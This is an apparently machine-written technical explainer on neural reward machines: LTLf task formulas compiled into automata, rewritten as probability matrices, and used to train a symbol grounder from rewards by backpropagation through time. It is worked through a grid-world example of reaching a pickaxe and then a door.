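# Neural reward machines: temporal task specifications as differentiable automata that condition a learned policy

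## Tasks whose reward depends on history, and the reward machine

A neural reward machine is a tool for training an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. It is designed for tasks with several steps where the agent sees only raw data, such as camera images. It combines a reward machine with a neural network. The reward machine is a finite automaton that reads symbols describing what just happened ("at the door") and outputs the reward. The network estimates from each observation which symbol applies. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) introduced the combination. Researchers had built the earlier, purely symbolic reward machine to get around a restriction in the standard model of reinforcement learning.

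### When the current state is not enough

That standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set S of environment states, a set A of actions, a transition function p(s′ | s, a) giving the probability of the next state s′, a reward function r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. "Markov" means that the reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier. Most learning algorithms rely heavily on this property.

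In many ordinary tasks, the reward depends on more than the current state and action. Umili and colleagues use a small Minecraft-style grid world with a pickaxe, a gem, a door and a cell of lava. In its harder version, the agent receives at each step a 64-by-64-pixel colour picture of the grid with itself in it. Suppose the task is to reach the pickaxe and then the door, and the agent now stands on the door cell. It has earned the reward only if it went to the pickaxe first, but the picture shows only where it is now. The same picture and action should therefore produce a reward after one history and none after another, so no function r(s, a) can express the task. The reward has to be a function of the whole sequence of states and actions so far. Such a reward is non-Markovian, and the model that allows it is a non-Markovian reward decision process.

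The problem affects the policy as well as the reward. Suppose a corridor has five cells, with the pickaxe at the left end, the door at the right end and the agent starting in the middle. A deterministic policy that sees only the current picture always makes the same move from the middle cell, so it can reach the pickaxe or the door but not both. A policy that moves left or right with equal probability in the three inner cells and turns back at the ends does finish the task, but takes 28 steps on average. An agent that knows whether it has the pickaxe needs 6.

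Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) point out in *LTLf/LDLf Non-Markovian Rewards* that a designer cannot write such a reward as a table, because the number of possible histories has no bound. The remedy, which they trace to work by Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove in 1996, is to describe the reward in a compact language and add to the state a record of the part of the past that matters. Their example is a robot that should bring coffee only after someone asks for it. Once the state includes one extra bit for whether someone has asked, the reward for bringing coffee is Markovian again. The remaining problem is to find the smallest record that is sufficient, since solving a decision process takes more computation as its number of states grows.

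### Symbols and machines

To keep the record from depending on every pixel, a designer fixes a finite alphabet P of symbols, each naming something relevant to the task. Umili and colleagues use five symbols for the grid world: pickaxe, gem, door, lava and empty cell. The labelling function L: S → P maps each environment state to the symbol that is true in that state.

This version assumes that exactly one symbol holds at each step. Earlier papers on reward machines let L return a set of true propositions, so that an agent could be at the door and carrying mail at once. *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) notes that one can treat every possible set as a letter of a larger alphabet, so the difference matters little in principle. However, k independent propositions give 2ᵏ letters. With exactly one symbol per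 step, recognising the symbol becomes a plain classification problem, which suits a neural network.

A Moore machine is a finite automaton whose output depends only on its current state. Formally it is a tuple (P, Q, O, q₀, δ, λ), where:

- P is the input alphabet, Q a finite set of machine states and O a finite set of outputs
- q₀ is the initial machine state
- δ: Q × P → Q is the transition function
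- λ: Q → O is the output function.

The machine processes a string by starting in q₀ and applying δ once per symbol. The reward machine that Umili and colleagues use combines a Moore machine, whose outputs are numbers, with the labelling function L. When the environment moves to a new state s′, the machine moves from q to q′ = δ(q, L(s′)), and the agent receives the reward λ(q′).

Definitions of a reward machine vary. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018), which coined the term, attached rewards to transitions between machine states and let each reward be a function of the environment state and action. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) moved the reward functions onto the states and kept a simpler variant with plain numbers on the transitions. Putting numbers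 on transitions sometimes saves a few machine states, but putting them on states lets the reward be read from the machine state alone.

### Writing the task as a formula

Drawing an automaton by hand is tedious and easy to get wrong, so designers usually write a formula and compile it into an automaton. The common language is linear temporal logic (LTL), which computer scientists first used to specify how concurrent programs should behave. LTL adds operators about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". It describes infinite sequences, but its variant LTLf uses the same syntax for finite ones, which suits training episodes that end.

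De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, give the exact meaning. Three operators carry most of the load here:

- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") is true at step i if ψ is true at some step j, with j equal to i or later, and φ is true at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates "true until φ": φ holds now or at some later step.
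- G φ ("globally φ") abbreviates ¬F¬φ: φ holds now and at every later step.

The running example, "reach the pickaxe, then the door", becomes F(a ∧ F b), where F means "eventually", a means "at the pickaxe" and b means "at the door". The formula requires a to hold at some step, and b to hold at that step or a later one. Because we assume only one symbol per step, a and b can't hold together, so b must come after a. The agent may also visit the door before the pickaxe, as long as it returns to the door afterward. The sequence b, a, b therefore satisfies the formula, while b, a does not yet.

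Umili and colleagues build their test tasks from three patterns. The last column gives the number of states in the smallest automaton for n different symbols, still assuming one symbol per step.

| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Machine states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in any order | F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ | Reach each item at least once | 2ⁿ |
| Visit in sequence | F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ)) | Reach the items in this order | n + 1 |
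| Always avoid | G ¬p₁ ∧ … ∧ G ¬pₙ | Never touch any of these | 2 |

The number of states grows fastest in the first row because the automaton needs a separate state for each subset of the items the agent may have reached, so three items in any order already take eight states. A fixed order needs fewer states because the automaton only tracks how far along the list the agent is. Designers combine the patterns with "and", for instance to ask for two items in order plus a third at any time.

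### From formula to rewards

In *LTL and Beyond*, Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019) compile a formula into a reward machine in two steps. They first translate the formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. They then attach rewards to the automaton.

For the first step, the construction that Brafman and colleagues describe tracks obligations, the parts of the formula that the agent still has to satisfy. At the start, the only obligation is the whole formula, φ = F(a ∧ F b). When a arrives, either this a is the one that counts, which leaves the obligation F b, or the relevant a is still to come, which leaves φ. Because both branches are possible, the automaton at this stage is nondeterministic. To make it deterministic, one follows all branches at once and treats each set of live branches as a single state.

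So the automaton begins in {φ}. Reading a leads to {φ, F b}. Reading b from there discharges the obligation F b and gives {φ, ✓}, where ✓ marks a branch with nothing left to satisfy. A set is accepting if it contains ✓. One more a produces {φ, F b, ✓}, which is accepting too. These last two sets accept whatever follows, so minimisation, a standard procedure that merges states with identical futures, folds them into one. Three states remain. (LTL progression, which rewrites the formula itself after every step, is a close relative of this procedure.)

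Let c stand for every symbol other than a and b. The transition table is then:

| Machine state | On a | On b | On c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, waiting for a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, waiting for b | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2, done | 2 | 2 | 2 | +1 |

An agent that wanders past the door, finds the pickaxe and returns to the door might produce the symbols c, b, a, c, b. The machine starts in state 0, moves through states 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, and outputs rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and +1.

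In the worst case, the size of the translated automaton is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. One exponential comes from removing "until" and related operators, and the other from removing the branching. Camacho and colleagues and Brafman and colleagues both report that the growth is less severe in practice, and tools exist for the translation.

The second step is to choose the outputs, which determine what reward the agent receives and when. Pannacci and colleagues give a reward of +1 once the sequence so far guarantees that the formula is true whatever happens next, −1 once it guarantees that the formula is false, and 0 otherwise. In the automaton, a state therefore gets +1 if it and every state reachable from it are accepting, −1 if no accepting state is reachable from it (a dead state), and 0 otherwise.

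In the table above, state 2 is reachable from every state, so there is no dead state and the machine never outputs −1. An agent that makes no progress gets zero reward at each step until the episode ends. The task needs a prohibition to make failure possible. The formula ¬lava U (a ∧ (¬lava U b)) requires the same sequence with no lava on the way. Its automaton has a fourth state, state 3, which the machine enters from state 0 or state 1 on reading "lava" and never leaves. This dead state outputs −1. Pannacci and colleagues use a longer version of the same design: egg, then pickaxe, then door, avoiding lava throughout.

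They write the prohibition with "until" rather than "globally" because no finite stretch of good behaviour guarantees that an agent will stay off the lava forever. Under the three-valued scheme, G ¬lava can therefore produce −1 but never +1, and the same is true of any conjunction that contains it. With "until", the prohibition lapses when the agent reaches its goal, and success becomes final. LTLf avoids the problem by evaluating G ¬lava on the finite episode alone, so an episode in which the agent stays off the lava counts as a success.

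Another problem is that state 2 outputs +1 at every step the machine spends there, so an agent could collect the reward indefinitely. Pannacci and colleagues end the episode as soon as the reward is +1 or −1. In a task about bringing coffee to an office, Camacho and colleagues add a clause to the formula so that the agent receives the reward only once.

Camacho and colleagues' scheme also handles several tasks together. Given formulas φ₁ to φₙ with rewards r₁ to rₙ, it compiles each formula into its own automaton, runs all the automata in parallel, and at each step adds up the rewards of those that accept. They prove that the combined machine gives exactly the specified rewards and needs no more states than the product of the separate automata's sizes, so two three-state automata need at most nine. The same automaton can also output rewards in other ways, such as grading them by the distance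 to the nearest final state, which Umili and colleagues prefer.

### Why the machine state repairs the Markov property

The machine state is the record of the past that the picture lacks. To see that it is a sufficient record, build a new decision process whose states are pairs (s, q) of an environment state and a machine state. The actions stay the same. The probability of moving from (s, q) to (s′, q′) under action a is

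- p(s′ | s, a), if q′ = δ(q, L(s′))
- 0, otherwise,

and the reward for arriving in (s′, q′) is λ(q′).

The environment draws s′ from s and a, the machine computes q′ from q and the label of s′, and the reward follows from q′. Earlier steps matter only through the current pair (s, q), so the new process is an ordinary Markov decision process. Its policies also match those of the original problem, because an agent in the original environment can run the automaton alongside its own experience, act on the pair, and collect the same rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues state this equivalence for reward machines, and Brafman and colleagues for rewards written in LTLf. Since every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, an agent that observes (s, q) can act optimally without remembering earlier steps.

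In the corridor, the pair distinguishes "middle cell, machine state 0" from "middle cell, machine state 1". The policy can go left in one and right in the other, and any standard learning algorithm can learn this. The state space grows from 5 cells to 15 pairs, though the agent never visits some of them. Updating q after each step and passing it to the agent as one more input is enough, so the product doesn't have to be constructed explicitly.

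The argument requires the environment's transitions to be Markovian. If the lava moved on a timer that the picture did not show, adding this automaton's state would not help.

### Two lines of work, and what both take as given

Reward machines grew out of a 2018 observation by Toro Icarte and colleagues that learning algorithms treat the reward as a black box, even though someone has to program it, and that there is little reason to hide that code from the agent. Access to the reward machine shows the agent that its task has stages. It also lets the agent reuse each experience by computing what the reward would have been in every other machine state, a technique called counterfactual experience.

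A parallel line of work began from logic. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018), named after the devices that control droids in *Star Wars*, separates the agent from an authority that imposes rules on it. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party under the rule that everyone gets exactly one of each and minors get no alcohol. The authority's sensors register guests' ages and what each guest has already had, but the robot's do not. The authority evaluates the rule, written as an LTLf formula, on its own features and sends the robot extra reward and the current state of the automaton. The robot needs that state to behave differently at different stages of the rule. De Giacomo and colleagues show that under general conditions the robot can learn to comply as far as possible without seeing the features that the rule mentions.

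Both lines are limited to what a machine with finitely many states can express, and such a machine cannot count without bound. With a few extra states, it can reward the third visit to the door, but it cannot check that the agent delivered exactly as many parcels as it picked up when that number has no upper limit. Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning*, lift part of this restriction by adding a stack, a last-in-first-out memory. LTLf is somewhat less expressive than finite-state machines. De Giacomo and Vardi give the example "the sequence has even length", which a two-state automaton recognises and no LTLf formula expresses. Neither limit matters for tasks like "fetch this, then go there, and stay off the lava".

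The heavier burden is on the designer, who has to supply a classical reward machine with a labelling function and an automaton, or a formula to compile into one. The automaton is often easy to specify, since people can usually say what they want done, but the labelling function can be hard to write. Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, complain that someone has to write a suitable one by hand for each environment and task, and that most off-the-shelf environments do not come with one. Their solution drops the symbols and labels the automaton's transitions with conditions on the raw state, such as inequalities on the agent's x and y coordinates. That works well when the observation consists of a few numbers with a known meaning. But a 64-by-64 colour picture consists of 12,288 numbers, and nobody could write "the agent is at the pickaxe" as an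 inequality over them. A neural network could learn to recognise that condition from labelled pictures, but somebody would have to label them. Umili and colleagues keep the symbols and the automaton, and train the network from the rewards alone.

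## The machine written as matrices and a state distribution

Training a network from rewards requires knowing how a small change in the network's output would change the predicted reward. The transition table of an ordinary reward machine provides no useful information about this. It takes exactly one symbol and returns exactly one machine state, so an output of "70 percent door" must first be converted to either "door" or "not door", and a slight change in the 70 usually alters nothing. Umili and colleagues replace the table with matrices and the single machine state with a vector of probabilities. The predicted reward is then computed from the symbol probabilities by addition and multiplication, so gradients can pass through the calculation.

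### The parts and the update

Formally, a neural reward machine (NRM) is a tuple (S, P, Q, R, q₀, δₚ, λₚ, sg). S, P, Q and q₀ are the same as for an ordinary reward machine, and R is the finite set of reward values. The last three entries are that machine's transition, output and labelling functions, softened so that each returns probabilities. In matrix form they become:

- **Grounder output p(t):** one probability per symbol, adding up to 1. Any neural network will do if it ends in a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into such probabilities.
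- **Transition matrices Mᵢ:** one square matrix per symbol. The entry in row q and column q′ is the probability of moving from machine state q to q′ on symbol i.
- **Reward matrix Mᵣ:** one row per machine state and one column per distinct reward value.

The machine also carries a state distribution q(t), a row vector that starts with a 1 at the initial state and 0 elsewhere. When observation s(t) arrives, the machine computes

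- p(t) = sg(s(t))
- q(t) = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) · q(t−1) Mᵢ
- r(t) = q(t) Mᵣ.

The second line computes the next state distribution under each symbol, then averages these distributions using the weights that the grounder assigned to the symbols. The output r(t) is a distribution over reward values. The machine therefore treats rewards as categories and can predict only values that have a column in Mᵣ. The task of visiting three items in any order has eight machine states and four graded reward values, so its Mᵣ has eight rows and four columns.

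The same tuple and equations had appeared a year earlier in a workshop paper, *Visual Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and colleagues, 2023). It combined two of the group's projects, one on learning what symbols look like from image sequences and an LTLf formula, and one on learning automata with a specially built recurrent network. The 2024 version also accepts observations other than images, such as the agent's coordinates.

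### Pickaxe, then door, with an unsure grounder

Take the running example F(a ∧ F b) in a grid that holds only a pickaxe and a door, so that c now means "empty cell". Each symbol's column in the transition table becomes a matrix. Every row has a 1 in the position of the next state:

| From machine state | Row of Mₐ (pickaxe) | Row of M_b (door) | Row of M_c (empty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, waiting for a | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
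| 1, waiting for b | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2, done | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

M_c is the identity matrix, because an empty cell never changes the machine state.

The machine starts with q(0) = (1, 0, 0). For the first picture the grounder outputs (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so it probably shows the agent at the pickaxe, with a 10 percent chance each of the door and an empty cell. A pickaxe would send the state distribution to (0, 1, 0). A door or an empty cell would leave it at (1, 0, 0). The weighted average is

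q(1) = 0.8 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.1 · (1, 0, 0) + 0.1 · (1, 0, 0) = (0.2, 0.8, 0).

For the second picture the grounder outputs (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The product q(1)Mₐ is (0, 1, 0), since a pickaxe would put the machine in state 1 wherever it was before. A door would move only the 0.8 already in state 1, so q(1)M_b is (0.2, 0, 0.8), and q(1)M_c is just q(1). Hence

q(2) = 0.1 · (0, 1, 0) + 0.7 · (0.2, 0, 0.8) + 0.2 · (0.2, 0.8, 0) = (0.18, 0.26, 0.56).

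If the only rewards are 0 and +1, the rows of Mᵣ are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the predicted reward r(2) is (0.44, 0.56), which means a 56 percent chance of +1. Umili and colleagues prefer graded rewards, which give each of the three machine states a different reward. Mᵣ is then the identity matrix, up to the order of its columns, so predicting the reward is the same as predicting the machine state.

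### What the probabilities mean

One can check the result by listing all nine sequences of two symbols, multiplying the grounder's probabilities along each, and grouping the sequences by the state the automaton ends in.

| Final machine state | Sequences and their probabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | bb 0.07, bc 0.02, cb 0.07, cc 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 1 | aa 0.08, ac 0.16, ba 0.01, ca 0.01 | 0.26 |
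| 2 | ab 0.56 | 0.56 |

The totals match q(2). *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) proves by induction on the number of steps that they always do, for a closely related model with the same kind of update. Any sequence that ends in state q consists of a shorter sequence ending in some state q′, plus one more symbol that takes q′ to q. Summing over q′ and the last symbol gives the update. For 30 observations and five symbols, the update needs only 30 rounds of small matrix products, while enumerating the sequences would mean going through 5³⁰ of them, about 10²¹.

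The totals equal the true state probabilities if two conditions hold. The grounder's probabilities must be correct, which they are not at the start of training, and the symbols at different steps must be independent given the pictures. The second condition justifies multiplying probabilities along a sequence, but it often fails, for instance because a grounder that misclassifies one picture will misclassify the next identical one. The grid's layout also makes the symbols at different steps dependent. In the five-cell corridor, no agent can be at the pickaxe and then at the door one step later, but the update would still give that sequence a probability of 0.56 because the matrices describe only the task, not the layout.

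Manginas and colleagues compare the update to that of a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes at random and produces the observations. In their version, the observations drive the changes of state instead, as they do in the NRM update. The NRM update never uses a later observation to revise how it interpreted an earlier one, and probability that has reached "done" stays there.

Fuzzy logic, which works with degrees of truth, is another way to soften an automaton, and an earlier system from Umili's group used it. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of fuzzy logic for LTLf. In the product version, "x or y" has the value x + y − xy, which is correct for independent events. But door and empty cell are mutually exclusive, so for the first picture above the rule would give state 0 a value of 0.1 + 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.19 instead of the correct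 probability of 0.2, and the three values would no longer add up to 1.

How much this matters depends on the task. Manginas and colleagues trained both kinds of system to classify 30-step image sequences as following or breaking a rule, with one label per sequence. On the simplest rule, the system using probabilities reached an accuracy of 1.0 and the one using fuzzy logic reached 0.98. On the most complex rule, which had six machine states and five propositions, the accuracies were 0.97 and 0.5. Half the test sequences followed the rule, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

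### A certain grounder gives back the ordinary machine

If the grounder assigns probability 1 to a single symbol at each step, p(t) has one 1 and zeros elsewhere (a "one-hot" vector). Only that symbol's term remains in the sum, so q(t) = q(t−1)Mᵢ. If q(t−1) is also one-hot, the multiplication selects the row of Mᵢ that encodes the next machine state as a one-hot vector. For the symbols c, b, a, c, b, the product (1, 0, 0) M_c M_b Mₐ M_c M_b equals (0, 0, 1), the same "done" state that the transition table gives. With a perfect grounder, an NRM is therefore equivalent to an ordinary reward machine.

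The same construction works for any deterministic automaton. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) uses it for state-space models, a family of sequence models that update their memory by a linear rule at each step. One coordinate per machine state is always enough, and some automata, such as those that count in a cycle, need fewer.

Umili and colleagues get definite symbols and states from an uncertain run by taking the most probable entry of each vector at each step. This discards information in the full distributions, so the chosen symbol and state can be inconsistent with each other. If the first grounder output were (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the most probable symbol would be the pickaxe, which leads to state 1. But the state distribution would be (0.6, 0.4, 0), making state 0 the most probable, because the door and the empty cell both leave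 the machine in state 0.

### Comparison with a recurrent network

A recurrent neural network also reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a vector as its memory. In the simplest kind, the Elman network, the new memory is

h(t) = σ(W x(t) + U h(t−1) + b),

where x(t) is the input, W, U and b are learned weights, and σ is a function that squashes each number into a fixed range. Umili and Capobianco (2024), in *DeepDFA*, the published form of the group's automaton-learning network, set this equation beside the matrix form of a probabilistic automaton. Both summarise the past in a vector of fixed size and apply the same weights at every step. Both also let training pass gradients back through the whole sequence.

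An Elman network adds the contributions of the input and the memory, then applies a squashing function to the sum. The NRM multiplies them, since the symbol probabilities determine which matrix acts on the state distribution. Networks with this multiplicative form are called second-order. Li, Precup and Rabusseau (2020), in *Connecting Weighted Automata, Tensor Networks and Recurrent Neural Networks through Spectral Learning*, prove that on sequences of discrete symbols, second-order networks without a squashing function compute exactly the same functions as weighted automata, which are automata with arbitrary numbers on their transitions. The correspondence is one to one and preserves the model's size. They also note that such networks extend weighted automata to inputs that are continuous vectors. A grounder's output is one of these vectors. The NRM's recurrent part is therefore a linear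 second-order network in which the matrix entries are probabilities and each row adds up to 1.

The restriction makes squashing unnecessary. A weighted average of such matrices also has rows that add up to 1, so the state distribution remains a distribution however long the episode lasts. Less restricted models have to enforce stability separately. The model in *On the Expressiveness and Length Generalization of Selective State-Space Models* (2024) resembles an NRM in using a softmax of the input to mix a small set of matrices (5 to 20 in the experiments). But it learns those matrices freely, so it has to rescale the mixture at each step to keep the memory from growing without limit.

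The larger difference is that someone who knows the task can write the NRM's matrices down before training and interpret them afterwards. If an agent walks past the door, q(t) shows whether the machine put most of its probability on "waiting for a". The units in an ordinary recurrent network have no such labels. The matrices are also correct for sequences of every length, whereas a trained network may fail on sequences longer than those it trained on. They need no training data either, because the formula determines every entry. A machine with five symbols and eight states has 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 transition entries. A standard recurrent network with two layers of 50 units, the size that Umili and colleagues use for comparison, has about 31,000 weights to learn when it reads the agent's two coordinates. The NRM's grounder still needs training.

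In exchange, the NRM is less flexible than a general recurrent network. Its state distribution stores only progress on the specified task, not where the agent saw the door. If the formula is wrong and the matrices stay fixed, more experience will not correct them. A general recurrent network can in theory represent any computable function, including those that require unbounded counting, which no finite automaton can do.

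### One symbol at a time

A softmax output makes sense only if exactly one symbol holds at each step. Pannacci and colleagues call this the Declare assumption, after a language for modelling business processes. The assumption is easy to satisfy in a grid where each cell holds at most one item, but other environments need adjusting. For example, they also test agents that move freely on a plane with coloured circular zones, and they place the zones so that none overlap.

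Treating every set of propositions as one symbol avoids the assumption, but five propositions then need 2⁵ = 32 transition matrices and a grounder with 32 outputs. With |P| symbols and |Q| machine states, the matrices take |P| · |Q|² numbers to store, and a straightforward update takes about as many multiplications. For a machine with eight states, going from 5 symbols to 32 raises the number of entries from 320 to 2,048, and twenty propositions would need about 67 million. A graphics card could still hold those matrices, but the grounder would have to distinguish more than a million combinations, most of which the agent would never see.

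Manginas and colleagues avoid the list of sets by having the grounder give each proposition its own probability, so five propositions need five outputs. Each transition of the automaton is labelled with a logical formula. In their example, a camera films a driver, and the automaton leaves its first state when the driver is tired or the road is blocked. If the grounder gives 0.8 for "tired" and 0.3 for "blocked", the probability of that transition is 1 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86. Computing a formula's probability can be very slow, so they convert each formula once, before training, into a fixed circuit of additions and multiplications. For their most complex rule, one training update on 16 sequences of 30 images took 0.08 seconds.

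This approach assumes that the propositions are independent within a step. A grounder that can't distinguish a pickaxe from a gem would give each a probability of 0.5, and the formula "pickaxe and gem" would then get 0.25 even if the two never occur together. A softmax over symbols can represent the two as mutually exclusive, so it suits grids with one item per cell better.

Both approaches still require building the automaton, which for long formulas can take far more computation than running it. Pannacci and colleagues found the translation too slow to do during training and prepared the automata for 10,000 formulas in advance. Andreoni and colleagues object to this translation and also to the update, because each step has to wait for the one before. (Matrix multiplication is associative, so a program can multiply the transition matrices in groups and in parallel, but it then multiplies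 whole matrices together instead of a vector by a matrix, which is worthwhile only for small automata.) Their system skips the automaton and computes a fuzzy degree of truth directly from the formula, without requiring symbols to be mutually exclusive. They report accuracy similar to that of the probabilistic automata of Manginas and colleagues, and much better scaling. However, the system evaluates a finished sequence from the end backwards and returns one number for the whole. A reinforcement learning agent needs the current stage of the task during an episode, which an NRM provides.

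### Three ways to use the machine

The grounder's weights, the transition matrices and the reward matrix of an NRM can each be given or learned. Umili and colleagues distinguish three uses of NRMs according to which of these the designer knows.

If the designer knows all three, the machine is used only for reasoning. It maps observations to state distributions and rewards, and the environment need not supply any reward. All the techniques used with ordinary reward machines still apply, including counterfactual experience. Row k of the averaged matrix Σᵢ pᵢ(t)Mᵢ gives the next-state distribution that would have followed if the machine had been in state k, so one observation gives a next-state distribution for every machine state.

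If the designer knows none of them, the machine has to learn everything from recorded observations and rewards, by adjusting its parameters until it predicts the observed rewards with high probability. Dewidar and Umili (2025) did this in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*. The designer still chooses how many symbols and machine states to allow, but the transition and reward matrices become trainable. A softmax with a temperature pushes their rows towards one-hot vectors.

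In the cases between these, the designer knows some parts and trains the rest. The *Visual Reward Machines* paper tested two such cases on a small scale. In one, the grounder's output was given but noisy, and the machine learned seven small textbook automata from it. As the noise grew, its accuracy fell less than that of an exact, logic-based method, which had to round each noisy symbol to the nearest definite one.

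In the other case, the automaton was given and the system learned only the grounder. The task was to collect a pickaxe and a gem in any order and then reach the door, avoiding lava. The data were 40 recorded episodes of 30 pictures each, with 32 episodes used for training and eight for testing. The system learned to predict the rewards accurately, although it could not reliably tell the gem from the pickaxe. A conventional image network with a recurrent network on top reached only 40 percent accuracy on sequences, largely because it almost never predicted the rarest rewards. Eight test episodes are too few to measure the gap precisely. Umili and colleagues made this second case the main subject of their 2024 paper, where the grounder trains while the agent learns to act.

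## Training the symbol grounder by backpropagation through time

When the automaton is known, the grounder trains on recorded episodes, each a sequence of observations with the reward received at every step. The automaton's matrices stay fixed, so training can improve the machine's reward predictions only by changing how the grounder maps observations to symbols.

Umili and colleagues score the predictions with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Let P(t) be the probability that the machine gave to the reward observed at step t. For an episode of T steps the loss is

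L = −ln P(1) − ln P(2) − … − ln P(T).

The loss is zero if the machine assigned probability 1 to every observed reward, and it grows without limit as any of these probabilities approaches zero. If the automaton rules out a reward that the environment gave, such as +1 after a single step of the task "pickaxe, then door", no grounder can make the loss finite, and the automaton must be wrong for this environment.

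Systems that classify finished sequences get less supervision than a grounder trained on an agent's episodes. In the experiments of Andreoni and colleagues, the image network gets one yes-or-no label per sequence, whereas the agent's grounder gets a target at every step. However, their images are drawn independently at random at each step, so every symbol appears often, but the images an agent's grounder trains on depend on the route the agent takes.

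### The backward pass

Backpropagation through time (BPTT) computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the grounder's weights. It unrolls the machine over the episode, making a copy of the grounder and the state update for each step, with the state distribution linking each copy to the next. It then applies the chain rule from the last step back to the first. Because the copies share one set of weights, the gradient for each weight is the sum of its gradients at all the steps.

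Write Aₜ = Σᵢ pᵢ(t) Mᵢ for the averaged transition matrix at step t, so that q(t) = q(t−1) Aₜ. Let g(t) be the gradient of the loss at q(t), a column vector with one entry per machine state. The state distribution affects the loss in two ways. It determines the predicted reward at step t, and it feeds into the next state distribution and so into all later rewards. Hence

- g(T) = ℓ(T)
- g(t−1) = ℓ(t−1) + Aₜ g(t).

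Here ℓ(t) is the local loss term. Its entry is −1/P(t) for each machine state that pays the observed reward and 0 for the others. The gradient for the probability of symbol i at step t is then

∂L/∂pᵢ(t) = q(t−1) Mᵢ g(t).

The product q(t−1) Mᵢ is the state distribution at step t if the symbol is certain to be i. The forward pass has computed q(t−1), so one backward pass through the episode gives the gradient for every symbol at every step.

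In the running example, the grounder output (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) for the first picture and (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for the second, in the order pickaxe, door, empty cell, and the machine gave success a probability of 0.56. Suppose that the agent does receive +1 at step 2. The loss is −ln 0.56 ≈ 0.58. Only state 2 pays +1, so

g(2) = (0, 0, −1/0.56) ≈ (0, 0, −1.79).

The matrix A₂ has the rows (0.9, 0.1, 0), (0, 0.3, 0.7) and (0, 0, 1), which gives

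g(1) = A₂ g(2) ≈ (0, −1.25, −1.79).

The gradient for "door" at step 2 is (0.2, 0, 0.8) · g(2) ≈ −1.43, and the gradient for "pickaxe" at step 1 is (0, 1, 0) · g(1) ≈ −1.25. All the other symbols get zero. (The reward of 0 at step 1 was certain, because one symbol cannot complete the task. It adds nothing to the loss. It does add −1 to the gradient of every symbol at step 1, but the softmax cancels anything that is the same for all symbols.)

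A negative gradient means that raising the probability would lower the loss. Each gradient's size is the probability of success if that symbol were certain, divided by the current probability of success, 0.56. If the second picture certainly showed the door, success would have a probability of 0.8, and 0.8/0.56 is 1.43. If the first picture certainly showed the pickaxe, the probability would be 0.7, and 0.7/0.56 is 1.25.

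### Rewards as soft labels

At a given step, let pₖ be the probability the grounder assigns to symbol k, and let zₖ be the softmax input for that symbol. If Gₖ is the gradient of the loss with respect to pₖ, the gradient with respect to zₖ is pₖ (Gₖ − Σⱼ pⱼ Gⱼ).

Consider a single reward, observed at that step or later. Let P be the probability that the machine gave it, and let Pₖ be the probability it would have given if the symbol had certainly been k. The machine's update is linear in the symbol probabilities, so P = Σₖ pₖ Pₖ. The loss −ln P therefore has Gₖ = −Pₖ/P, and the weighted sum Σⱼ pⱼ Gⱼ is exactly −1. Substituting gives

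∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − pₖ Pₖ / P.

By Bayes' rule, the last term is the probability that the symbol was k given the reward. So the gradient is the grounder's current probability for k minus this posterior probability.

An image classifier trained on labelled pictures has the same gradient, except that the last term is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A reward therefore acts as a label for each picture that came before it. The label is soft because it can spread over several symbols when the reward doesn't determine which one is correct. The table shows the labels in the running example for a reward of +1 at step 2 and for a reward of 0.

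| Step and symbol | Grounder's output | Label if the reward is +1 | Label if the reward is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, pickaxe | 0.80 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1, door | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1, empty | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2, pickaxe | 0.10 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 2, door | 0.70 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 2, empty | 0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |

Success after two steps requires the pickaxe first and the door second, so both labels are certain. The gradients on the softmax inputs are −0.2 for "pickaxe" at step 1 and −0.3 for "door" at step 2. One gradient step of size 1 would raise the predicted chance of success from 0.56 to about 0.66. A reward of 0 means only that at least one of the two readings was wrong, and training on it lowers the probabilities of both, with a larger push on the less certain one.

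The labels come partly from the grounder, since Bayes' rule uses its current output as the prior. If the grounder assigns high probability to a wrong reading that predicts the rewards as well as the right one, the labels will reinforce it. Whether such readings exist depends on the task.

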